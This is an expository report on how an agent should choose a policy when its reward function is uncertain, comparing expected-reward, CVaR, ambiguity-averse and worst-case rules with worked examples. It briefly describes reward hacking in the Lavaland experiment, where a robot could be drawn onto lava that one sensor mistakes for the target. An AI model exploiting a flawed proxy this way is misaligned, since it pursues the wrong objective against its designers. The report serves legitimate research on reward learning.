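# Which risk measure should govern policy choice when the reward itself is uncertain

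## A probability distribution over rewards, and what it means to be cautious about it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. A *reward function* attaches a number to each thing that can happen: points for reaching a goal, say, and a deduction for hitting a wall. A *policy* is a rule that says, possibly at random, what the agent does in each situation. The *return* of a policy is the total reward it earns on average under a given reward function, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. For a policy π and a reward function r,

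J(π, r) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where sₜ and aₜ are the situation and the action at step t, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E averages over chance, both in the environment and in the policy's own choices if it randomises.

If the designer knows the reward r, the task is to find the policy with the highest J, which can still be hard. Very often the designer does not know r. Nobody can fully specify good driving, for example, so engineers have the agent infer the reward from human behaviour or judgements, or they write a rough version by hand. This evidence narrows the set of candidate rewards but leaves more than one. The agent ends up with a probability distribution over reward functions and must choose a single policy. The choice depends on how much weight to give the candidates under which a policy does badly, and researchers disagree about this.

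### Why the evidence leaves many rewards possible

More data would not always resolve uncertainty about the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions fit even infinite data equally well. If two rewards lead an expert to behave in exactly the same way, no number of demonstrations can separate them. The simplest case is doubling every reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Comparisons have a similar limit, because they cannot separate two rewards that rank every possible course of events identically.

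Real evidence is also finite, which leaves even more candidate rewards possible. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) bound what a designer can convey: a message of k bits, such as a compressed file of human choices, carries at most k bits of information about the true reward.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent does not need to identify the true reward if all the remaining candidates lead to the same outcome. Problems arise when the candidates recommend different actions, which tends to happen with things the evidence doesn't cover, such as a type of terrain that no demonstrator crossed.

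### Where a reward posterior comes from

Call each candidate a *reward hypothesis*. The *reward posterior* is the probability distribution over these hypotheses after the agent has taken the evidence D into account, and Bayes' rule gives it:

P(r | D) = P(D | r) · P(r) / P(D)

The prior P(r) is how plausible we consider each hypothesis r before we see the evidence D, and the likelihood P(D | r) is how probable D would be if r were the true reward.

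In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the evidence about the reward is a set of demonstrations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard likelihood, which assumes that the demonstrator picks an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and β expresses how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. If β is 2 and the demonstrator is choosing between two actions whose Q-values differ by 1, they take the better one about 88% of the time. Updating on the demonstrations therefore shifts probability toward reward hypotheses under which the observed actions are good choices.

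Preference comparisons work similarly. A person says which of two stretches of behaviour is better, and a hypothesis gains probability if it gives the preferred stretch the higher return. According to Marklund and colleagues, common practice with language models is to fit a neural network to such choices and derive one proxy reward from it. This keeps only a single point of the posterior. A designer's hand-written reward function can also be evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats it as an observation about what the designer wants, made with particular environments in mind.

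The last common source of a distribution over rewards is an ensemble of separately trained reward models. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats each member as one hypothesis, starts with equal weights, and raises the weight of members that better predict held-out data. An ensemble is a rough substitute for a posterior, because models that share training data can make the same mistakes.

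All of these are approximations, and some are poor. Bajgar and colleagues tested two fast methods on 100 random grids, measuring how often the true reward of a square fell inside the method's 90% interval. It did so 90% of the time with their own method but only 52% of the time with an older one, AVRIL, whose posterior was therefore far too confident. No rule for choosing a policy can correct this, because being cautious about the hypotheses in a posterior doesn't protect against a reward to which the posterior wrongly gives almost no probability. The designer must also supply β, and in their tests, slightly underestimating the demonstrator's reliability did less harm than overestimating it.

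### From one policy to a spread of returns

A fixed policy may earn a high return under one reward hypothesis and a low return under another. Since the agent does not know which hypothesis is true, the policy's return is a random variable, J(π, R), where R is a reward function drawn from the posterior.

This is easy to compute. Posteriors usually come as a list of sampled reward functions, sometimes with a probability for each, because exact formulas exist only in special cases. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) run the policy and score the recorded behavior under every reward on the list. This takes more computation than scoring it under one reward, but the policy doesn't have to be run again.

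To choose between policies the agent has to compare whole distributions, and a *risk measure* makes this possible by turning each distribution into one number. Write ρ for the measure. The agent then picks the policy with the highest value of

ρ( J(π, R) ).

If ρ is the average, the agent maximises expected reward. If ρ is the lowest value that any plausible hypothesis gives, the agent follows the worst-case rule. Other measures fall between these two and give some extra weight to the hypotheses under which a policy does badly. Being cautious about the reward roughly means giving those hypotheses more weight than their probabilities.

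The posterior describes how uncertain an agent is about the reward, and the risk measure determines how cautiously it should act given that uncertainty. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) compares a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object in the road with a vacuuming robot that comes across an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The two machines may be equally uncertain about the reward associated with what they have found, but the car should slow down or change lanes, while the robot can be much less cautious because the stakes are lower.

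Some methods blur the division between belief and caution. Qiao and colleagues first weight their ensemble members by fit, then shift weight towards the members that predict lower rewards. They do this because reward models trained on the successes of a strong system overrate a weaker system's chances of success. The part of the shift that offsets this bias corrects the belief. Any further shift is caution, and the final weights do not show how large each part is.

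It also follows that a policy is risky only relative to a posterior. Bajgar and colleagues scored policies in grids on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the policy that is optimal under the true reward gets 100. When they evaluated that optimal policy under a posterior inferred from five demonstrations of five steps each, its average score fell to 64, and its average over the worst 10% of hypotheses was about −4. The scores fell because the policy passes through squares that the demonstrations never covered, and an agent with only that evidence cannot know that those squares are fine.

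### Ignorance about the reward is not bad luck

The word "risk" covers two kinds of uncertainty. *Safe RL* (Petrik, 2023), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a farmer deciding how much pesticide to use. The season's profit depends on the weather and on how the pest responds to the chemical. Uncertainty about the weather is *aleatoric*, because the weather is a matter of chance and would remain so even if the farmer knew everything about the pest. Uncertainty about the pest's response is *epistemic*, because the response is a fixed fact that the farmer doesn't know and could partly learn from a trial plot.

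Uncertainty about the reward is epistemic because it comes from the agent's ignorance of the human's preferences. Much of the research labelled "risk-averse" instead concerns aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. Petrik reserves that label for the aleatoric case and uses "soft-robust" for the epistemic one. Javed and colleagues observe that earlier work on risk-averse and robust reinforcement learning mostly assumes a known reward function and focuses on uncertainty in how the environment behaves. Distributional reinforcement learning also deals with chance, since it learns the full distribution of returns, rather than just the average, under one reward function. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single reward with a distribution over reward functions and carefully distinguishes this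 from a distribution over returns. The usual risk-averse methods protect an agent against an unlucky run, but not against pursuing the wrong objective.

In the expression ρ(J(π, R)), J averages over chance before ρ is applied, so ρ acts only on uncertainty about the reward. A policy therefore counts as free of risk if its average result is the same under every reward hypothesis, even if its results vary widely from run to run. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément et al., 2026) uses the same two layers for agents that know the reward but not how the environment behaves. Its objective first averages over chance, then applies a risk measure over the unknown model.

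### The crossing example

Bajgar and colleagues give a small example in which the choice of rule changes the action. An agent on a grid knows the reward of every square except one, and it has seen a single demonstration that is consistent with that square being either worth crossing or worth avoiding. Under the posterior mean, cutting through the unknown square has a value of 8.0 and going round has a value of 5.2, so the agent cuts through. Subtracting two posterior standard deviations as a penalty for uncertainty lowers the value of cutting through to 2.7, and the agent goes round.

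The posterior in that case is close to a bell curve. For bell curves, most of the usual risk measures reduce to the mean minus a penalty for spread, and they differ mainly in the size of that penalty. They differ in more than that when the distribution is lopsided, with a small chance of disaster. One such distribution appears in a simulated navigation task from Javed and colleagues. A robot, modelled as a single moving point, heads for a goal, and grey regions of uncertain value lie on the way. Javed and colleagues suggest thinking of these regions as grass, which is usually easy to cross but may conceal mud or holes. If we ignore the penalty for distance and the time spent inside a region, the robot can either cross or take a detour.

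| Reward hypothesis | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Return from crossing | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Return from the detour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Positive numbers in the table are gains, although the original formula subtracts these values as penalties. Taken literally, the formula would make crossing a loss on average and turn the −500 into a large gain. The original text describes crossing as favourable on average with some chance of being highly unfavourable, which fits only if positive numbers are gains.

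The average return from crossing is −25 − 2 + 0 + 12 + 20 = +5, so an agent that maximises expected reward crosses. The lowest return is −500, so an agent at the other extreme, which follows the worst-case rule, takes the detour.

They also respond very differently to small errors in the posterior. Moving one percentage point of probability from the +50 hypothesis to the −500 one lowers the average from +5 to −0.5, which reverses the first agent's decision. The second agent takes the detour as long as the −500 hypothesis counts as plausible, whether its probability is 0.05 or one in a million.

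Because the uncertainty is epistemic, repeating the trip does not average it out. Suppose the robot crosses a hundred times and learns nothing new about the reward. The value of crossing is one unknown fact, the same on every trip, so the total is a hundred times whichever value is true, and with probability 0.05 that total is −50,000. If the value were instead drawn afresh from the table on every trip, good and bad trips would tend to offset each other, and the average per trip would drift towards +5.

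The robot could also toss a fair coin and cross only on heads. Under each hypothesis, the return of this mixed policy is half that of crossing: −250, −20, 0, 20 or 25. The robot never loses 250 on a single run, because it either crosses or does not. That figure is an average over the coin toss, and J averages over chance before the risk measure is applied.

Higher numbers are better throughout this report, so the agent always maximises the risk measure, whereas much of the finance literature measures losses and minimises them. The *tail fraction* is the share of worst cases that a measure covers, so 0.05 means the worst 5%. Brown and colleagues and Javed and colleagues both write 0.95 for the worst 5%, while Bajgar and colleagues write 0.1 for the worst 10%. Petrik, a co-author of both papers that use the high numbers, uses the low ones in the lecture slides. For the crossing policy, a tail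 fraction of 0.05 covers only the −500 hypothesis, 0.10 adds the −40 hypothesis, and 1 covers the whole distribution.

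## The case for maximising expected reward

An agent that maximises expected reward makes the crossing for an average gain of 5, even though it assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that crossing is worth −500. Defenders of the rule say that whether this is as reckless as it looks depends on what the −500 measures. If it measures utility in the technical sense, they argue, it already includes all the caution that the person concerned wants.

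### What a utility already contains

The argument rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives four axioms about a person's preferences between lotteries:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
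- **Transitivity:** someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the person prefers.

A person whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function of the outcomes, called utility. The preferences determine this function except for its zero point and its unit.

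The numbers therefore describe a person's preferences between gambles. Suppose someone's utilities are −500 for the worst crossing, 0 for the detour and +50 for the best crossing. This person is indifferent between the detour and a lottery with a 1 in 11 chance of the worst crossing and a 10 in 11 chance of the best, because the lottery's expected utility is also 0. Someone who dreaded the worst crossing more would accept only a smaller chance of it. If their utility for it were −1,000, the average for crossing in the running example would fall from +5 to −20, and an agent maximising expected reward would take the detour.

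On this view, an attitude to risk is part of the utility function. The philosopher Lara Buchak, who rejects the view, illustrates it in *Risk and Tradeoffs* with Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more money. Alice prefers $50 to a coin toss between nothing and $100, because the second $50 adds little utility. Within expected utility theory, all risk aversion about money takes this form. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) explains that the various definitions of risk aversion in this theory are all equivalent to having a utility curve that flattens as the amounts grow.

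If rewards are utilities, they already reflect a person's aversion to risk, so applying a risk measure to them counts that aversion twice. The person with utilities of −500 for the worst crossing and +50 for the best would accept a gamble with a 5% chance of the worst and a 95% chance of the best, since its expected utility is 22.5. An agent that ranks policies by CVaR with a tail fraction of 0.05 considers only the −500 and refuses the gamble on that person's behalf.

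CVaR also violates independence. Let an agent rank two policies by their average over the worst half of cases:

| Reward hypothesis | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Return of the steady policy | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| Return of the variable policy | 0 | 10 | 100 |

The steady policy scores 4 and the variable policy scores 5, so the agent picks the variable one. If it then learns that hypothesis 3 is false, the other two become equally likely, the variable policy's score falls to 0, and the agent switches to the steady policy. But both policies earn 100 under hypothesis 3, so hypothesis 3 gave no reason to prefer either. An agent that maximises expected reward picks the variable policy both times. *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution* (2025) proves that value-at-risk has the same problem: for any tail fraction, mixing two lotteries with the same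 third one can reverse their ranking.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as known, but the probabilities in a reward posterior are degrees of belief. Leonard Savage extended the argument to beliefs in 1954, replacing independence with the *sure-thing principle*, which rules out the same kind of reversal. Averaging over reward hypotheses also requires a unit of return to mean the same thing under each hypothesis, and many researchers doubt that it does.

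### One planning problem instead of many

Expected reward is also cheap to compute. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, in which the weight of each situation and action is the average number of times the policy meets it, with later visits discounted. Write d(s, a) for that weight under policy π. Then

J(π, r) = Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a)

The weights depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so averaging over the posterior gives

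E[ J(π, R) ] = Σ d(s, a) · E[ R(s, a) ] = J(π, E[R])

An agent that maximises expected reward can average the reward hypotheses and then plan once for the mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proved this for agents that learn from demonstrations, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With a thousand sampled rewards, the agent solves one ordinary planning problem, whereas most other risk measures require it to track a thousand returns for every policy it considers.

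The same policy also minimises expected regret, the average shortfall from the best policy under the true reward. The agent's choice cannot affect the best achievable return under each hypothesis, so minimising the average shortfall is the same as maximising the average return. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this fact. Ramachandran and Amir state a broader result for any norm that combines shortfalls across starting situations, but their proof covers the case where the shortfalls are added up. An agent trying to keep the *largest* shortfall small on average could need a different policy.

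An agent may not need an explicit posterior over rewards. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. A network that minimises squared error learns the average reward given the behaviour, which is all a risk-neutral planner needs. They prove that, with enough data from people who behave like those the system will later serve, the method does as well on average as any method using the same evidence.

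The drawback is that the agent ignores everything about the posterior except its mean. It treats the uncertain region in the crossing example like a region certain to be worth +5, and it may drive over lava that its designer never thought about if the average over hypotheses makes lava look harmless. The posterior's spread does matter to a risk-neutral agent if it can gather more evidence before committing, because the evidence could change its choice.

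### The optimizer's curse

A common worry about maximising an estimated reward is that, among many policies, the one with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their illustration, which *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth exactly 0, and an analyst estimates each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With thirty options, this disappointment grows to about 2. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some simulated figures in the paper, but disappointment still shrank as the true values lay further apart.

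Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. Suppose the true values of three options also vary, following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of the variation in the estimates is then error, so Bayes' rule halves every estimate. The highest raw estimate averages about 1.2, and halving it gives about 0.6, which matches the chosen option's average true value.

The posterior mean E[ J(π, R) | D ] is by definition the average true return of policy π given the evidence D. The agent uses only D to choose a policy, so the posterior mean is as accurate for the chosen policy as for any other, however many policies the agent searches. Correcting estimates this way involves no aversion to risk. *AISC team report* (2023), by a team at the AI Safety Camp research programme, gives the full derivation.

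Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse inflates the valuation, but the decision itself may be fine. If all the errors are the same size, correcting them leaves the ranking unchanged. If they differ in size, the choice can change too. A commenter on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labelled 50. The other nine labels may be wrong by up to about 20 coins either way, and the highest of them is 60. All nine boxes actually hold 45 coins. Anyone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45, while someone who knows roughly how many coins such boxes hold marks the 60 down and takes the box marked 50. Marking the label down gives a better estimate of the mean, though it may look like caution.

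### Whether better priors are enough

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what people care about once somebody optimises it hard. Some alignment researchers have argued that maximising expected utility can cope with this if the agent's model of its own uncertainty is complete enough. Armstrong (2018), in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, gives an example with 1,005 quantities that an agent can increase. Humans care about 105 of them. The agent knows five of these, but does not know which of the remaining 1,000 are the other 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and each quantity has diminishing returns. If the agent maximises only the five known quantities, it spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest. If it maximises the expected average of all 105, it also spends some of its budget on the other 1,000, but almost nothing on a few "stiff" quantities that cost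 40 times as much to raise.

Armstrong then changes the utility to the *lowest* of the 105 quantities, on the grounds that human values are fragile and losing any part of them is terrible. The agent still maximises an expectation, but it now behaves conservatively. Once there are about 40 stiff quantities, humans almost certainly care about at least one of them, so the agent raises all 1,005. The caution comes from the utility function, which builds in the assumption that people cannot trade one value off against another.

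In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) doubts that this solves the problem. If each candidate reward is slightly wrong and unsafe to optimise, their average is one more slightly wrong reward. The incentive to hedge between candidates is also weak. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the true reward has a posterior probability of 0.4. A policy that earns 0 under the true reward and 1 under all the others has an expected return of 0.6, while a policy that does the opposite has only 0.4. Demski concludes that a hypothesis needs more than half the probability to be sure of any consideration. Armstrong replied that this holds only if utility is roughly linear in resources. If the true reward falls steeply when some key quantity runs out, the agent will usually protect that quantity even if it assigns that reward only a modest probability.

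That reply works only if the posterior includes the steep losses. Demski's more basic objection is that the guarantees of Bayesian reasoning usually require the truth to be among the hypotheses, which a system much simpler than the world cannot ensure. The AISC team reached a similar conclusion. In one of their examples, each action's measured score contains an error whose typical size varies from action to action. An ideal Bayesian avoids the actions with the highest scores, since these most likely reflect large errors. But if the agent is wrong about the errors, its corrected estimate becomes another flawed measure to over-optimise.

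No risk measure can correct a wrong posterior, so Demski's objection is not by itself a reason to prefer one over another. It does show how much the Bayesian answer to the optimizer's curse depends on the posterior being right, and current methods sometimes produce badly overconfident posteriors.

### What comparison scores measure

The double-counting argument assumes that learned rewards are utilities, and often nobody has checked. Many reward models come from people's choices between two definite outcomes, such as two answers from a chatbot. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual model, which applies to comparisons the same exponential rule as for demonstrations. For two outcomes a and b this gives

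P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(a) − r(b))))

With β set to 1, if people prefer answer A to answer B 88% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, the fitted scores for each pair are about 2 apart, and B's score is halfway between those of A and C. A risk-neutral agent then treats B as equal to a coin toss between A and C, though nobody was asked to compare them. The 88% reflects how consistently people choose, which depends partly on how easy the difference is to notice.

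Scores for disasters are even harder to estimate from people's choices. When two outcomes' scores differ by 10, people choose the worse outcome only about once in 22,000 comparisons. No realistic dataset could distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 500, because people would choose the same way in nearly every case. The crossing decision depends on such a score. If crossing were worth −700 instead of −500 under the worst hypothesis, its average would fall from +5 to −5.

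Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, give an example of what such data leave out. Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and they have a 50% chance of getting a table. Nate goes to the fashionable restaurant anyway, while Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only how they rate the two dinners could not predict their different choices.

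A defender of expected reward can answer that the fault lies in the measurement, and that the scores need rescaling, which is possible without a risk measure. Designers could ask people to choose between gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires, or learn from demonstrators who act where chance plays a part, since a person who avoids a slippery shortcut reveals something about their attitude to risk. This answer is fair in principle, but until someone has done the rescaling, the charge of double counting fails, because the scores do not yet include people's aversion to risk. Rescaling may also be difficult in practice. Clatterbuck and colleagues review decades of experiments in which most people do not behave as expected utility maximisers, so their choices between gambles may not fit any single utility function.

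### Buchak's challenge to independence

Buchak argues that those experiments don't just show that people are irrational. Besides Alice, she describes Bob, who values the second $50 exactly as much as the first but would still rather have $50 for certain than toss a coin for $100. Expected utility theory can only describe Bob as if the second $50 mattered less to him, as it does to Alice. Buchak thinks this misdescribes Bob, who cares about the gamble as a whole and wants a guaranteed minimum.

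In Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility*, an option's value starts from its worst outcome. Each step up to the next better outcome then adds the size of the step, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that far. The risk function r belongs to the person, and r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility. With r(p) = p², a coin toss between $0 and $100 is worth $25 to someone who values money linearly. For the crossing, treating the returns as utilities, the same function gives

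−500 + 0.95² · 460 + 0.9² · 40 + 0.7² · 40 + 0.4² · 10 ≈ −31

so the agent takes the detour. Risk functions that curve upwards, as this one does, give extra weight to bad outcomes. Applied directly to returns, they produce the spectral risk measures, including CVaR.

The rule also fits a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Maximising expected utility cannot produce both preferences, whatever utilities the three amounts have, because together they violate independence. An upward-curving risk function can allow both, because a fall in the chance of winning from 100% to 99% then lowers a gamble's value more than a fall from 11% to 10%.

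A theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin makes it harder to put all caution into the utility function. Suppose someone would turn down a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth. If they maximise expected utility, they must also turn down a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount, however large, which is absurd. A utility function curved enough to explain ordinary caution about small stakes implies far too much caution about large ones.

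Defenders of independence have two main replies. The first is to describe outcomes in more detail, so that ending up with nothing after refusing a sure million counts as worse than just ending up with nothing. This keeps the axiom, but the reward then depends on what the agent could have done instead, which ordinary reward functions leave out. The second is to cite Peter Hammond's 1988 proof that anyone who departs from expected utility will either be inconsistent over time or stop judging options purely by their consequences. Buchak's side can accept that drawback to some extent. A contributor to *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, an online discussion, adds that the "expected" in expected utility does not follow from the axioms that protect people against exploitation, at least in von Neumann and Morgenstern's version.

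Buchak argues that some aversion to risk is permissible and that each person may choose their own risk function, including the neutral one. Her argument gives a designer no reason to build a particular tail fraction into a machine that acts for someone else.

### When one posterior is too precise

Computing expected reward also requires a single posterior. If an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, many people would rather bet on red than on black, yet would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the opposite, so no single probability distribution fits both. Economists call this dislike of gambles with unknown probabilities *ambiguity aversion*.

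In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that fits these choices. It ranks options by their lowest expected utility across a set of probability distributions. The rule satisfies a weakened independence axiom, which *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) lists as *certainty independence* and which applies only to mixtures with a sure outcome.

In the crossing example, suppose the designer thinks the probability of −500 could be one percentage point higher or lower, with the probability of +50 changing by the same amount in the opposite direction. The expected return of crossing then lies between −0.5 and 10.5, and the agent takes the detour. If the designer became sure of the 5% figure, the same agent would cross. Its caution comes from doubt about the posterior, not from the spread of returns alone.

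Other rules are milder. One in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a weighted average of the expected value under the best estimate and the lowest expected value. Here it recommends crossing if the best estimate gets more than 1/11 of the weight. Smooth ambiguity models assign a probability to each distribution in the set, then average a concave function of the expected returns so that bad results count for more.

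In reward learning, there is good reason to doubt a single posterior. Schwarzer and colleagues recount that many combinations of a reward and a way of pursuing it fit the same behaviour, and that preferring simple explanations does not settle which combination is right. In some settings, a tiny error in the assumed model of behaviour can cause an enormous error in the inferred reward.

A strict Bayesian would also put probabilities on the models of behaviour and average over them, which again yields a single posterior. The evidence may never settle those probabilities, but it does not settle the boundaries of a set of distributions either, and the choice of policy can depend on those boundaries. With a margin of 0.9 percentage points instead of 1, the lowest expected return of crossing is 0.05 and the agent crosses. A designer who trusts no probabilities, and can say only which hypotheses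 are plausible, would have to include every distribution over those hypotheses in the set. The lowest expected return is then the lowest return under any single hypothesis, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule becomes the worst-case rule.

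## The case for planning against the worst plausible reward

The worst-case rule, also known as max-min, needs only a set of plausible rewards. If 𝓡 is that set, the rule picks the policy that achieves

max over π of [ min over r in 𝓡 of J(π, r) ]

If the true reward is in the set of plausible rewards, the policy's return cannot fall below its lowest value over that set. The rule doesn't use the probabilities of those rewards, so errors in them cannot weaken the guarantee.

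### A guarantee without probabilities

Some evidence narrows the possible rewards to a set without showing which of them are likelier. For example, if a person says that one route is at least as good as another, the agent can only discard the rewards that score the first route lower. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, defend worst-case choice on this ground. They observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set and plan as if it were true, without estimating the possible loss. Their approach calculates the largest possible loss before deployment. If that loss is too high, the designer must collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

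For planning, they measure loss as regret. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) also uses regret, because maximising the lowest return tends to produce very conservative policies. A policy incurs regret only where another policy would have done better. In the crossing example, an agent that maximises its lowest return never crosses, while one that minimises its largest regret crosses with probability 1/11.

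The worst-case rule is fairly cheap to compute when only the reward is uncertain. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, reduces it to a linear program for any finite list of hypotheses. The program looks for the visit weights d(s, a) of a feasible policy and the largest number t such that

t ≤ Σ d(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a) for every hypothesis i

The best policy may have to randomise. Suppose there are two actions and two hypotheses about the reward. Under one hypothesis, the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. Under the other, the rewards are reversed. Always taking the same action guarantees only 0, but choosing by a fair coin toss at each step guarantees an average of 1/2 per step.

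Grand-Clément also proves a duality result, which implies that the worst-case policy is an optimal policy for some weighted average of the hypotheses. The agent therefore acts as if it were maximising expected reward under the least favourable probabilities rather than its own.

### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the rule to rewards that a designer writes by hand. In their example, an engineer tests a robot on dirt and grass and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the engineer never considered. Designers choose such a reward, or *proxy*, because it produces good behaviour in the environments they have in mind, so it provides little evidence about the true reward for anything those environments lack.

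They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares crossed. Let w be the true weights, and let φ be the average feature totals of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment. The likelihood is

P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ)

Here w·φ is the true return of that behaviour, and β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives

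P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy the designer could have written. Without this division, a reward that scores all behaviour highly would gain probability for no good reason. Computing Z(w) exactly means solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of proxies. The other sums over courses of behaviour instead, which amounts to treating the proxy's behaviour in training as if it were β expert demonstrations.

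They tested the method in *Lavaland*, a grid world whose training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map has 5% lava. There were four conditions:

- **Side effects:** the robot has an indicator for every terrain, including lava, but never meets lava in training.
- **Reward hacking:** two sensors agree about every square in training. On the test map, lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
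- **Raw observations:** the robot has no indicator for lava. It sees 50 numbers for each square, whose distribution depends on the terrain. The designer fits a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
- **Classifier features:** the robot sees the same numbers, but a classifier first labels each square as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy scores the label.

The experiment compared the new method with a robot that took the proxy literally, using the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. With terrain indicators, the new method reliably avoided lava. It did about as well on raw observations, although nobody had told the robot that lava existed. All the methods did much worse with the classifier, which often mislabelled at least one lava square as the target.

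### Why uncertainty alone does not keep the robot off the lava

The posterior alone does not keep the robot out of the lava, because the training map contains no lava. Two rewards that differ only in their weight on lava fit the proxy equally well, so the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. If the prior is symmetric around zero, the mean weight is zero, and an agent that maximises expected reward treats lava as neutral. If grass is worth −0.2, the agent prefers crossing lava to crossing grass.

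Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore drew a set of weights from the posterior and had the robot plan for the worst of them. With a symmetric prior, the chance that ten samples all give lava a positive weight is about one in a thousand, so the robot almost always has a reason to avoid it. In their version, the robot takes the lowest reward separately at each step and measures rewards against a baseline, and both choices affected the results.

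The experiment did not include a robot that maximised expected reward under the same posterior, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from caution. Given the argument about the average, most of the improvement in the side-effects condition probably came from caution. In the reward-hacking condition, averaging alone would have helped, because the evidence does not establish which sensor matters. If the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, a deceptive lava square is worth about 0.4 on average, well below the real target.

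The robot's caution also applies to good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and they expect that fixing this will require asking the designer.

### Doing at least as well as an expert

*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) gives a linear program for planning against the worst reward over a whole route. The algorithm, LPAL, assumes that the true reward is a weighted average of several known reward functions with unknown weights. It looks for the policy that maximizes the smallest advantage over a human expert across those functions. Copying the expert gives an advantage of zero, so up to estimation error LPAL's policy is never worse than the expert's, whatever the weights. Syed and Schapire had pursued the same objective with an iterative method in *A Game-Theoretic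 Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. On a 256 by 256 grid, LPAL took about 10 minutes and the fastest iterative version about 24. LPAL did less well when the expert was poor. In a driving simulator, an expert who drove fast but carelessly scored 8.25 on average over random weights, compared with 8.84 for LPAL and 9.83 for the iterative method. Many policies can share the same worst case, and LPAL does not choose well among them.

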